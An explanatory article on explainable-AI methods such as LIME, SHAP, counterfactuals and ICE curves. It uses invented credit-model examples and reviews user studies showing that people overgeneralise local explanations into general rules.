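# How people turn explanations of single machine-learning decisions into general rules

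## What does a local explanation say, and what does it leave out?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer program fits to examples. During training, the program adjusts the function's internal numbers until the outputs come reasonably close to the known answers. The trained model then takes a new case as a list of features (income, age, the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review) and returns an output such as a score or a category. Engineers call that output a prediction even when it isn't about the future, as when an image model "predicts" that a photograph contains a dog.

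Modern models can hold millions of internal numbers, and reading them would not help anyone see why one loan application failed. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to make such decisions understandable. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) merged the vocabulary of more than fifty earlier surveys, including the field's basic division between global and local explanations. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all the cases it handles, while a local explanation describes why it gave a particular output for one case. The usual argument for local explanations is that a global explanation of a complex model is hard to make both understandable and faithful to the model.

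People easily mistake a local explanation for a general rule. An applicant who learns that a recent job change lowered her score by 20 points may conclude that this lender marks people down for changing jobs, and may warn her friends. Experiments have found that people do generalize in this way. Whether she is right depends on facts about the model that her explanation does not contain.

### A credit model with three lines

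An invented lender illustrates those facts. Its model uses only two features, whether the applicant has recently changed jobs and whether they are at least 30. The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. One hundred people apply.

| Applicant | How many of the 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Has not changed jobs (any age) | 60 | 60 |
| Changed jobs, aged 30 or over | 30 | 40 |
| Changed jobs, under 30 | 10 | 70 |

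The score column is a complete global explanation. Nobody has such a table for a real credit model with hundreds of features. Each applicant in this example sees only a local explanation, and its contents depend on the method that produced it.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it raised or lowered one output. The two common methods are LIME and SHAP.

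Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method makes many altered copies of the case by switching parts of it off at random (words in a text, patches in an image) and collects the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and presents the few largest weights as the explanation. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation gives "sneeze" and "headache" positive weights and "no fatigue" a negative one. The weights approximate the model near one patient. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter a great deal across all patients may not matter near this one, and vice versa. The list of weights also doesn't show how far "near" extends.

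SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where in 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. With two features the calculation fits on a napkin. Take a reference applicant and the applicant whose score needs explaining. Swap the real applicant's features into the reference one at a time and note how the score moves at each swap. Do this in both possible orders, then average. If *v* stands for the score after a given set of swaps, the share of the job change is

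$$\phi_{\text{job}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{job}) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{job, age}) - v(\text{age})\big]$$

and the share of age follows from exchanging the two words. For an older job changer and a reference applicant who is also over 30 but stayed put, swapping in the job change takes the score from 60 to 40 in either order, and swapping in the age does nothing, because the two people fall in the same age band. The attribution is −20 for the job change and 0 for age.

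With more features there are more orders to average over. For *d* features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out feature *i*. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, proved that among explanations in the form of a sum this is the only one with three properties. The shares add up to the output, absent features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes in a way that makes the feature contribute more.

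The order matters only because features can interact. In a model that adds up separate effects, every order would give the same answer. In the lender's model, the effect of a job change depends on age, so averaging over the orders combines different effects into one number.

SHAP also needs a starting point, and Lundberg and Lee use the model's average prediction. Over the 100 applicants that average is 55, so the older job changer's shares would have to add up to −15 instead of −20, even though neither she nor the model has changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the simpler example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit if the starting point is (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it if the starting point is (1, 0). Both answers are correct, but a reader who sees only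 the shares cannot tell which starting point was used.

### Counterfactuals, curves and maps

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations with European data-protection law in mind, as something a company could give people without revealing its model. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The explanation gives the actual values of some features, alternative values for them, and the score the model would have produced with those alternatives and every other feature unchanged. Ideally, the alternative values are the closest ones to the actual values that change the outcome.

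For the older job changer at the invented lender, "had you not changed jobs, you would have scored 60 and got the loan" is a true counterfactual. Another is "had you been under 30, you would have scored 70", although she cannot act on it. Wachter and colleagues point out that several counterfactuals can hold for one case, and they suggest giving people a varied set. Each counterfactual gives the result of one specific change for one specific person, which an attribution need not do, but it doesn't cover other changes or other people. Most of the research uses this local form, according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which also sets out global forms.

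Even the applicant can read too much into the £45,000. She may assume that £50,000 would do at least as well, which holds only if the model's output never falls as income rises. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists this condition among several that people easily overlook. Two others are that the model stays the same until she reapplies and that the suggested change corresponds to something she can actually do. The last condition may not hold for the invented lender, because many people raise their income by changing jobs, which may worsen another feature the model uses.

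An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the model's output for one case changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. To draw it, a program copies the case many times, gives each copy a different value of the chosen feature, and plots the model's outputs. For the older job changer, the curve over age is at 70 before age 30 and at 40 from then on. This gives more information than a single counterfactual because it shows the output across the whole range of the feature and where the score drops. But for someone who did not change jobs, the curve is flat at 60. A reader who saw only one of these curves would wrongly conclude either that age is decisive for everybody or that it plays no part in the model. An ICE curve also doesn't show what happens when two features change together. With realistic data, some of the copies are absurd, such as a 19-year-old with twenty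 years of work experience, and the model returns an output for them even though its training data included nothing similar.

For pictures and text, the usual display is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. A common way to make one is to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The resulting map shows where the model is sensitive, but not what about the marked region matters (its colour, outline or texture) or what would happen to the output if the region were larger or missing.

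Sometimes the map also fails to show which features mattered. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a function that climbs steeply and then levels off, 1 − e<sup>−5x</sup>. The output rises by about 0.99 between x = 0 and x = 1, and the feature accounts for practically all of it. But the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.03, so a gradient map would leave the feature nearly blank. They also describe a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a trained model's internal numbers with random ones. If a map depends on what the model has learned, it should then change substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular technique, did not, which makes them poor evidence even about the single picture they are meant to explain.

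### Scope, and two ways to leave it

The scope of an explanation is the set of conclusions it can support. The attribution of −20 and 0 supports only a narrow conclusion, that this applicant scored 20 points lower than an applicant over 30 who had not changed jobs, and that the job change accounts for the whole difference. Overgeneralisation means applying an explanation to cases or questions outside its scope. The older job changer applies it to a new case when she warns a younger colleague that changing jobs will lower his score. A reader applies it to a new question when he treats a feature's share of the difference as a prediction of how the score would change if that feature were changed.

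Two quantities measure how good a rule is when it is extended from one case to others. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. Precision is the share of those cases in which the rule is right. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) used both to define a kind of explanation that gives a rule and its conditions, and later work such as *MAnchors* (2025) keeps the same definitions.

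The older job changer's rule is "a job change lowers the score". It applies to the 40 applicants who changed jobs, so its coverage is 40%. The rule is right for an applicant if their actual score is lower than the 60 they would have had without the change. It is right for the 30 older job changers, whose scores fell to 40, and wrong for the 10 younger ones, whose scores rose to 70, so its precision is 75%. If she adds "if aged 30 or over", coverage falls to 30% but precision rises to 100%, because the rule no longer applies to the 10 younger applicants it got wrong.

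Nothing in her explanation would have led her to add the age condition that her rule needed. Age got a share of 0, and a sensible reader drops features with a share of 0. It got 0 because she and the reference applicant were both over 30, so comparing them could not show the effect of age.

A rule's coverage and precision depend on the population as well as the model. Suppose the lender keeps its model but advertises to recent graduates, so that only 10 of the 40 job changers are over 30. The rule "a job change lowers the score" still covers 40%, but its precision drops to 25%. Research papers often use artificial populations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues computed both measures on variants of a sentence, made by replacing some of its words with random words of the same grammatical type. A rule that does well on these variants may not do as well on sentences that people write.

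If a rule lists its conditions, anyone can check whether a new case meets them. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats such a rule as a box in the space of possible inputs, with each case either inside or outside. LIME's weights come without such a boundary. *Anchors* illustrates this with a neural network that classifies sentences as positive or negative. LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight in one sentence, which was accurate there because the model treats "not bad" as praise. In a second sentence "not" had no such positive influence, but the first explanation didn't show where its weight stopped applying.

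### The younger job changer

A younger job changer applies to the same lender and scores 70. His attribution uses the same reference applicant, who was over 30, had not changed jobs, and scored 60. Adding the job change first lowers the score from 60 to 40, and adding his age then raises it to 70. Adding his age first leaves the score at 60, and adding the job change then raises it to 70. So the job change contributes −20 in one order and +10 in the other, an average of −5. Age contributes +30 and 0, an average of +15. The two averages add up to +10, the difference between his score and the reference applicant's, as they should.

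He reads that changing jobs lowered his score by 5 points, but undoing the change would lower it further, from 70 to 60. The −5 combines the effect of a job change on older people with its effect on people like him, and no applicant's score in the example would change by 5 points because of a job change. If the calculation had used a younger applicant who had not changed jobs as the reference, his job change would have received +10.

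A second invented lender shows why even a more careful reader cannot work back from the shares to the effect of the change. Its model starts everyone at 60, takes off 5 for a job change and adds 15 for being under 30.

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30, stayed (the reference) | 60 | 60 |
| Over 30, changed jobs | 40 | 55 |
| Under 30, stayed | 60 | 75 |
| Under 30, changed jobs | 70 | 70 |
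| His share for the job change | −5 | −5 |
| His share for age | +15 | +15 |
| Effect on him of undoing the job change | −10 | +5 |

Both lenders give him the same score and the same attribution, but undoing the job change would lower his score at one and raise it at the other. His score and the reference score are known, so a share of −5 fixes only the difference between the other two scores in the formula. An older person who changed jobs must score 20 points less than a younger person who stayed. Any two scores with that difference give the same attribution, and the younger person's score is the one he would get by undoing the change.

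The same method can test whether a rule drawn from one person's explanation applies to other people. A lender that gave 40 to every job changer and 60 to everyone else would produce −20 and 0 for the older job changer, as the first lender does, but her rule would always be right for this second lender.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem extends far beyond toy lenders. Their proof covers every attribution method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and where a model simply sums separate effects, each feature must get the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the case. They frame reading an attribution as a statistical test, in which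 the reader sees only the attribution and must decide between two claims about the model near the case, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, they show that the reader cannot in general do better than random guessing. A positive share does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a share of zero does not imply that changing the feature has no effect.

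That last misreading occurs in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured survival benefit. The example of the older job changer shows that this inference can fail, since her age got a value of 0 but a lower age would have raised her score from 40 to 70.

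The theorem concerns the worst case, so a way of reading attributions that fails for some models in the class may still work for many others. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate an average over simple polynomial models and run experiments on eight standard datasets, and they find failures there too. They note, however, that the usual attributions do support the inference for a linear model, and that a plain gradient is enough for very small changes. In other cases, they recommend changing the feature and running the prediction again. At the invented lender, this takes a single query, which returns 60. The lender can do this easily, but an applicant who has only a letter with two numbers on it usually cannot.

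### Picturing a person behind the score

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as reasons, intentions or concepts to something that is not human, can also mislead readers. "−20 for the job change" sounds like the judgment of a loan officer who thinks people who switch jobs are unreliable. Such an officer would probably hold a job change against a 25-year-old too, so a reader who pictures one has a reason to expect the rule to apply to that applicant as well. But the lender's model contains only three scores and the conditions under which each applies, not a view about reliability.

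Explanations of image labels can lead people to credit a model with a concept. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues used several patches of a dog to explain why Inception-V3, a neural network that labels photographs, had called one picture a beagle. They kept those patches and laid other photographs over the rest of the picture. The network still predicted "beagle", with more than 90% confidence, for images in which the animal had no legs, was under water or in the sky, or had a human body. A person who sees only the patches will naturally suppose that the network recognised a dog, and will expect its other predictions to reflect knowledge of dogs.

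## How often do people read a local explanation as a general rule?

Researchers don't yet have a good estimate. To get one, they would have to show people the explanation of one case, ask what the model will do with a different case, allow "I can't tell" as an answer, and compare the answers with what the model does. The studies that come closest each leave out at least one of these steps. Some record the assumptions people voice while they reason. Others test whether people notice that an explanation doesn't contain the answer to a question, or measure how well people think they understand the model. All of them use tables of features, often about credit or health, so the results may not hold for photographs or text.

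### From one applicant to another

The most direct evidence comes from *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), which reports interviews with only nine adults. All had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. The model was a three-layer neural network that used six features to score requests for a higher credit limit. Each participant read the profile of one applicant, Alex, whose request had scored 31, and then three local explanations of that score: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves.

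Later in the interview, the researchers asked participants to predict a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone. All nine applied the trends in Alex's ICE curves to other applicants. They assumed that a feature affects the model's score in the same way for every applicant.

That is true for some models, such as those that add up separate effects. In these models, everyone's curve for a given feature has the same shape, so the nine would have been right about the trends. They would have been wrong about the invented lender's model, because its curve over age depends on whether the applicant changed jobs. One applicant's curves don't show which kind of model produced them.

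All nine participants gave this answer, but the task pushed them towards it, because the researchers asked for a prediction and participants had only Alex's explanations to base it on. Using his curves was a reasonable guess, and their mistake was believing that the curves settled the matter. The finding also covers only what participants assumed, not how far off their predictions were. The researchers stopped recruiting once interviews no longer turned up new patterns of reasoning, which is a sensible way to collect a list of assumptions but not to measure how common each one is. Even if the nine had been a random sample of the public, the result would be compatible with a true share as low as two-thirds.

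A much larger experiment tested whether people keep applying explanations after they stop seeing them. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, paid 607 laypeople to play an investment game. In each round, a player had 10 units of money and read ten facts about a borrower, including how competitive, patient and agreeable the borrower was. The player could keep the money or invest it, which returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

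Players first judged ten borrowers on their own. They then judged 20 new borrowers with help from an AI system that predicted whether each would repay. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw a LIME explanation for every borrower, drawn as coloured bars. Finally, all the players judged the original ten borrowers again without help, and nobody told them that they had seen these borrowers before.

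Bauer and colleagues used these decisions to estimate how strongly each trait influenced the players at each stage. The LIME bars had shown high competitiveness as strong evidence against repayment and patience as evidence for it. After the bars were gone, players who had seen them gave competitiveness 149% more weight than at the start, and patience 59% more. The explanations caused this shift, since players who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change.

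The players kept only the parts of the explanations that agreed with what they already believed. At the start they relied most on agreeableness, which hardly mattered according to the LIME bars. They gave it 45% less weight while the bars were on the screen, then went back to their old weighting afterwards.

The weights they kept also made their decisions worse. In the last ten rounds, players who had seen explanations chose the more profitable option 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for players who had seen only predictions. The two groups had started at nearly the same rate, 60.7% and 60.3%. Much of the decline came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. Players who had seen explanations invested with them 44.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the other group, and so turned away people who would have repaid.

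Players had made the same error while the bars were still visible. When the AI system predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, players with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players without them. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so anyone who overruled it because of the competitiveness bar was counting that trait twice.

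This experiment differs in two ways from the case of the applicant who warns her friends about changing jobs. Each player had seen 20 explanations, so they had some reason to form a general view. That view was also about borrowers, and a player could come to believe that competitive people don't repay without having any opinion on what the model will do next. Still, the players applied what they had learned from local explanations to cases that none of those explanations covered.

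In a second experiment, Bauer and colleagues used a new case that differed much more from the old ones. They asked 153 people from the German property industry to estimate asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. One group worked alone, another saw a model's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with SHAP values. In those two cities, a high share of Green voters in the district had a SHAP value of about €652, and a low share had one of about −€613. All the experts then priced, without help, one flat in Chemnitz, a medium-sized eastern German city with a very different housing market.

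| What the experts had seen earlier | Chemnitz flat, low Green vote | Chemnitz flat, high Green vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Predictions and SHAP values | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

Experts who had seen the SHAP values priced Chemnitz as though the Green vote mattered there too. They even exaggerated its effect, since the gap in the last row is more than twice the €1,265 difference in SHAP values between the two kinds of district in Frankfurt and Cologne. This comparison is rough because different experts priced the two kinds of flat, and the effect for the high Green vote was significant only at the 10% level. The effect for the low Green vote was clearer and came mainly from experts who had changed their minds most about the importance of Green voters.

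Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how close their Chemnitz estimates came to actual prices. The explanations changed what experts thought a flat in another city was worth, but the experiment doesn't show that the estimates became less accurate.

### From one question to another

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support about the very case it explains. Before seeing the second applicant, the nine interview participants had two minutes with each of Alex's explanations and then answered four questions about him using only that explanation: which three features had the biggest impact on his score, whether his current value of a given feature helped or hurt, whether a higher value would raise or lower the score, and what he could change to reach 50. After each answer, they told the interviewer how they had reached it.

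No single explanation answers all four questions. SHAP values answer the first two, a counterfactual answers the last, and ICE curves answer the last two. Participants generally did well where the explanation held the answer. Where it didn't, many of them supplied an assumption that produced one. Xuan and colleagues list the assumptions and who made them:

| Explanation | What participants tried to learn | Assumption | How many of the nine |
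|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Whether a higher value would help | The sign and size of a feature's share show what a change would do | 4 |
| SHAP values | What Alex should change | The signs show which way to move each feature | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | Features in the smallest change mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Whether the current value helped or hurt | If the feature has to rise, its current value must have hurt | 4 |
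| Counterfactual | Whether a higher value would help | The effect continues in the same direction beyond the suggested value | 1 |
| ICE curves | Which features mattered most | The size or shape of the curve shows importance | 9 |
| ICE curves | Whether the current value helped or hurt | The position of the curve at the current value shows the contribution | 6 |
| ICE curves | How the model treats other applicants | Trends for one applicant hold for the others | 9 |

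The assumptions are understandable. One participant reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex needed to raise them. That would often be true in a points system where each feature has a separate effect. But the same reasoning would lead the younger job changer at the invented lender to undo his job change and lose points. Another participant told Xuan and colleagues that the on-time payment rate must have mattered most to Alex's score because its curve was the steepest. A steep curve shows that the score would change quickly if the payment rate changed, but it doesn't show how much the current rate contributed to the current score, which depends on what the rate is compared with.

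How often people overreach depends on which explanation they have and what they want to know. The last column ranges from one to nine, so a single rate would mean little. Excluding the question about other applicants, seven of the twelve pairings of explanation and question have no answer in the explanation. The nine participants therefore had 63 chances to overreach, and the table records 34 cases, a little over half. Xuan and colleagues also write that participants rarely concluded that the information was unavailable. That is hard to reconcile with the 29 chances in which the table records no overreach, unless some participants overreached in ways the table doesn't record.

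The table probably overstates participants' understanding on another point. All nine assumed they could add up the effects from several ICE curves to find out what Alex should change, and Xuan and colleagues count this as a correct use of the curves. It is correct only if the features don't interact. At the invented lender, the older job changer scores 40. One of her curves shows that undoing the job change would add 20 points, and another shows that being under 30 would add 30. Each curve is right on its own, but adding both effects to her score gives 90, while a younger applicant who has not changed jobs scores 60.

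In an earlier survey, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) put similar questions to far more people. They recruited 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. The models estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants worked with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and the rest with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. The researchers chose these simple models so that every explanation would be exactly right and any error would come from how participants read it.

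Each participant saw four explanations. One was a bar chart of each feature's importance over all cases. Another was a decision surface, a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed. The other two were a counterfactual and the model itself, shown as a flowchart or an equation with its coefficients. Each explanation came with two statements, which participants could mark as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of the statements, so the right answer for the other was always "cannot infer".

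For the decision surface, for example, one statement was that raising this person's glucose to 135 and leaving everything else alone would move the prediction from low risk to high. A reader can check this on the map. The other statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features in this person's result, which the map can't show because it has no information about the other five. The researchers had picked the two displayed features at random from those the model used, so their being displayed was no evidence that they were the most important.

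| Explanation | Scope | Correct when the explanation held the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | One person | 85% |
| Feature importance | All cases | 68% |
| Counterfactual | One person | 53% |
| The model itself | All cases | 50% |

When the explanation did not contain the answer, participants did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% chose "cannot infer". The share was significantly lower for each of the other explanations. Random guessing among the three options would have been right 33% of the time. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of their eight statements, although it was the right answer for four.

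These are the best numbers available on how often people overlook a gap in an explanation, but the real rate is probably lower. Quiz-takers tend to assume that a chart contains enough information to judge the statement below it. Some participants may also have answered from general knowledge. One of the statements was that, according to the model, a higher BMI and higher insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people have heard that BMI and diabetes are linked and would mark this as true whatever the chart looked like.

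Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also the most misleading. Their evidence comes largely from counterfactuals, which participants found hard to read but were less likely to overinterpret. Participants found the model itself even harder to read, yet they were not significantly better at seeing its limits than those of the two easy explanations. Confusion could also explain the result with counterfactuals, because a confused reader who answers "cannot infer" gets the unanswerable statement right by accident. Xuan and colleagues checked whether less confident participants gave that answer more often, and the difference was small (1.95 times against an average of 1.88). But they compared different people, so the check doesn't rule out that the same person gave that answer more often for the explanation they found confusing.

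The feature-importance chart was a global explanation, and in this part of the survey participants overreached in the opposite direction, from the whole model to a single case. A long bar for BMI means that the model relies heavily on BMI across all cases. It doesn't show whether BMI raised or lowered a particular person's risk estimate, but participants tended to think it did. People who have only one kind of explanation, local or global, use it to infer what the other would show.

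The survey did not test whether people apply an explanation of one person's decision to somebody else. For the decision surface and the counterfactual, the unanswerable statement was about the same person as the explanation. Participants who got it wrong had used an explanation that answered one question to answer a different one, as the interview participants did when they ranked features by their curves.

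Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They averaged 72 for the answerable statements and 67 for the unanswerable ones, so they had only a faint sense of the difference. People who were right about the answerable statements were more confident than those who were wrong, but for the unanswerable statements, people who overreached were more confident than those who recognized that the statements couldn't be answered. This reversal was statistically significant for feature importance and for the model itself, which are both global explanations. It was not significant for the decision surface or the counterfactual, so the survey gives no firm evidence that people who misread a local explanation are more confident than people who read it correctly.

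### From many explanations to a picture of the model

Seeing many local explanations may not teach people how far each one applies. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, suspected that it would mostly make people feel that they understood the model. They had in mind the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. For example, someone may rate their understanding of a crossbow highly, then lower the rating after trying to write down how it works. The effect is stronger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures such as baking, or film plots.

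Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people overestimate how well they understand a thing partly because, when they can name its parts, they tend to think they know how the parts work together. A table of SHAP values can encourage this mistake because it gives a number for every feature but doesn't separately show the interactions between features, which are averaged into those numbers.

Chromik and colleagues built such a table for an imaginary lending platform. Each of its 16 rows was a loan request with a predicted risk of default. A cell was red if the feature raised the prediction and blue if it lowered it, with deeper colours for larger effects. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. This one had 100 trees and used seven features. Participants could sort the table, load another 16 requests, or invent an applicant and see what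 the model predicted. They were therefore much better placed to learn how the model worked than an applicant with a single letter from the bank.

Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part in a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers with university degrees took part on their own. Both groups explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions, answered eight test questions, and then saw their results. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also knew the effects of particular values and how the features interacted. The crowd workers had an extra first step, in which they saw predictions without explanations.

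| Average rating after | With a moderator (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | (no such step) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the moderated group, 63% of people gave a lower rating at the end than they had after exploring the explanations, as did 72% of the crowd workers. Taking the test did not lower ratings, which stayed level or rose slightly until people learned how they had done. Writing an explanation lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with under seven for the crowd workers.

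Participants learned something about the model from the explanations and the simulator, but far less than they thought. In six of the eight test questions, they had to predict which of five bands the model would put a new applicant in. In the other two, they had to pick which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would get 1.86 of the eight right on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66.

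The first row of the table shows that crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, which added only 0.42. Most of their unjustified confidence came from looking at a list of applicants and predictions. Their final rating, 3.64, was lower than their first. Because the study didn't test workers after they saw the list and before they saw the explanations, it can't show whether, or how much, the explanations improved their predictions.

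It is also impossible to tell from a low score whether a participant applied a pattern too broadly, forgot it, or chose the band next to the right one. The evidence that people applied patterns too broadly comes from six members of the moderated group who thought aloud as they worked. One searched the columns for "global heuristics that always apply". Another sorted the table, drew new samples in quick succession, and soon declared that credit history influenced the prediction independently of everything else. A few samples later, he found an applicant who didn't fit the rule.

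Much of what participants learned came from exceptions like that one. One participant noticed an unusually strong colour in a cell, realised that features must interact, and began to investigate. Several copied an applicant into the simulator and changed one value at a time. All six realised that features interacted, though they often overestimated or underestimated the size of the interactions. Some said it was hard to know when to generalise from an exception and when to ignore it.

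Participants made up short rules to remember what they had seen, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk. Some of these rules left out a feature that also mattered, such as gender. Some participants also expected each feature to always push the prediction in the same direction, so that two dependents would have the same effect as one, but stronger. When they found a case that didn't fit, they called the model's behaviour illogical.

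Chromik and colleagues had asked all participants, including these six, to explore how the model makes its decisions and then rate how well they understood it, so it was natural to look for general rules. The study shows that people do this badly and overrate the understanding they gain. It can't show how many would have drawn a general rule from an explanation they consulted about only one loan.

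### Does training protect people?

Data scientists should be harder to mislead, since they know what an interaction is and many use SHAP at work. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year (*Interpreting Interpretability*). Five used SHAP with gradient-boosted decision trees, a model made of many small trees that correct one another's errors. Six used a generalized additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, so it can show each feature's effect directly. Everyone got a printed tutorial.

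Kaur and colleagues altered the data to imitate problems that data scientists meet in their jobs. For example, they replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38 for no reason connected with income. Only four of the 11 participants identified this problem. Three noticed that two features contained the same information about education under different names, and one noticed that three job categories were duplicates.

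A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists had similar results. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. They leaned towards deploying the model even when they found something about it suspicious. Some did so when the researchers showed them deliberately scrambled, nonsensical explanations, though this was less common among the more experienced.

This is good evidence that professionals misread explanations, but little evidence about whether they generalise from one case to all cases, because both tools also provide global charts and most of the planted problems concerned a feature's effect across the whole dataset. In the one task that came close to testing this, Kaur and colleagues gave participants local explanations for 20 people whom the model had misclassified and asked how to improve the model. The intended difficulty was that 20 cases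 are too few to support such a judgment, and they count eight of the 11 participants as having identified it. On this task, then, most of the data scientists recognised the risk of generalising from a few explanations.

Two other studies of practitioners give reason to worry about false transfer, but their reported findings do not measure it. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Collaris and co-workers found that practitioners' expectations of local feature importance did not consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. Someone who misunderstands what a method calculates will probably misjudge how far its results extend, though this is an inference from the finding. Chromik and colleagues report that users in a 2018 case study of fraud detection by Collaris, Vink and van Wijk did not question the validity of local explanations even when the researchers provoked them to.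 A fraud analyst who accepts every explanation may well apply the last one to the next case.

In the survey of 200 crowd workers, Xuan and colleagues found that people with more schooling did a little better on both the answerable statements and the unanswerable ones, for which the explanation lacked the necessary information. People with a background in science or engineering did better on the answerable statements, with 2.74 out of four correct against 2.46, but had no significant advantage in spotting the unanswerable ones. Neither did people who knew more about machine learning, although only seven of the 200 claimed even moderate knowledge, too few for a fair test. Participants who did well on the answerable statements scored about the same as everyone else on the unanswerable ones.

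The property experts also had training in the subject itself. German estate agents usually know that eastern and western housing markets differ, yet those who had seen SHAP values for the western cities of Frankfurt and Cologne still let them influence a price in Chemnitz, in the east. Their experience instead affected how they responded to the values. Bauer and colleagues found that experts who were unsure how much a balcony or a Green district was worth moved towards the SHAP values whether or not the values agreed with them. Confident experts moved much further when the values confirmed what they already thought.

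## Do people read a model's explanation as if a person had given it?

In the interviews about Alex's credit score, participants filled gaps in the explanations with assumptions. They may have made some of those assumptions because they pictured a person setting the score, like a loan officer who would hold a job change against anyone.

Researchers use the word anthropomorphism for several habits, and evidence of one is often not evidence of the others. People may describe a machine as human-like, believe that it has a mind, or predict its behavior as they would a person's, such as by asking what they would do in its place. A driver can call her car stubborn without trying to persuade it. A chess player can be certain that a program has no mind and still ask what it wants with her knight, because that is a quick way to guess its next move. Someone who predicts a credit model's decisions in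 the same way can misread an explanation without believing that the model has a mind or describing it as human-like.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone using this method on the invented lender might wrongly predict that it will mark down younger job changers too, reasoning that the lender wants its money back and believes that people who change jobs have unsteady incomes.

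*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the best-known account of when people anthropomorphize. According to *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of this research, the theory treats anthropomorphism as ordinary inference from what people know best. People know themselves from the inside and other humans from long experience, so they start from that knowledge when they can't see how something works. They are more likely to do this when they need to understand and predict the thing, or when they want company. For a rejected loan applicant, mainly the first reason applies, because they need to know what the lender will do next time.

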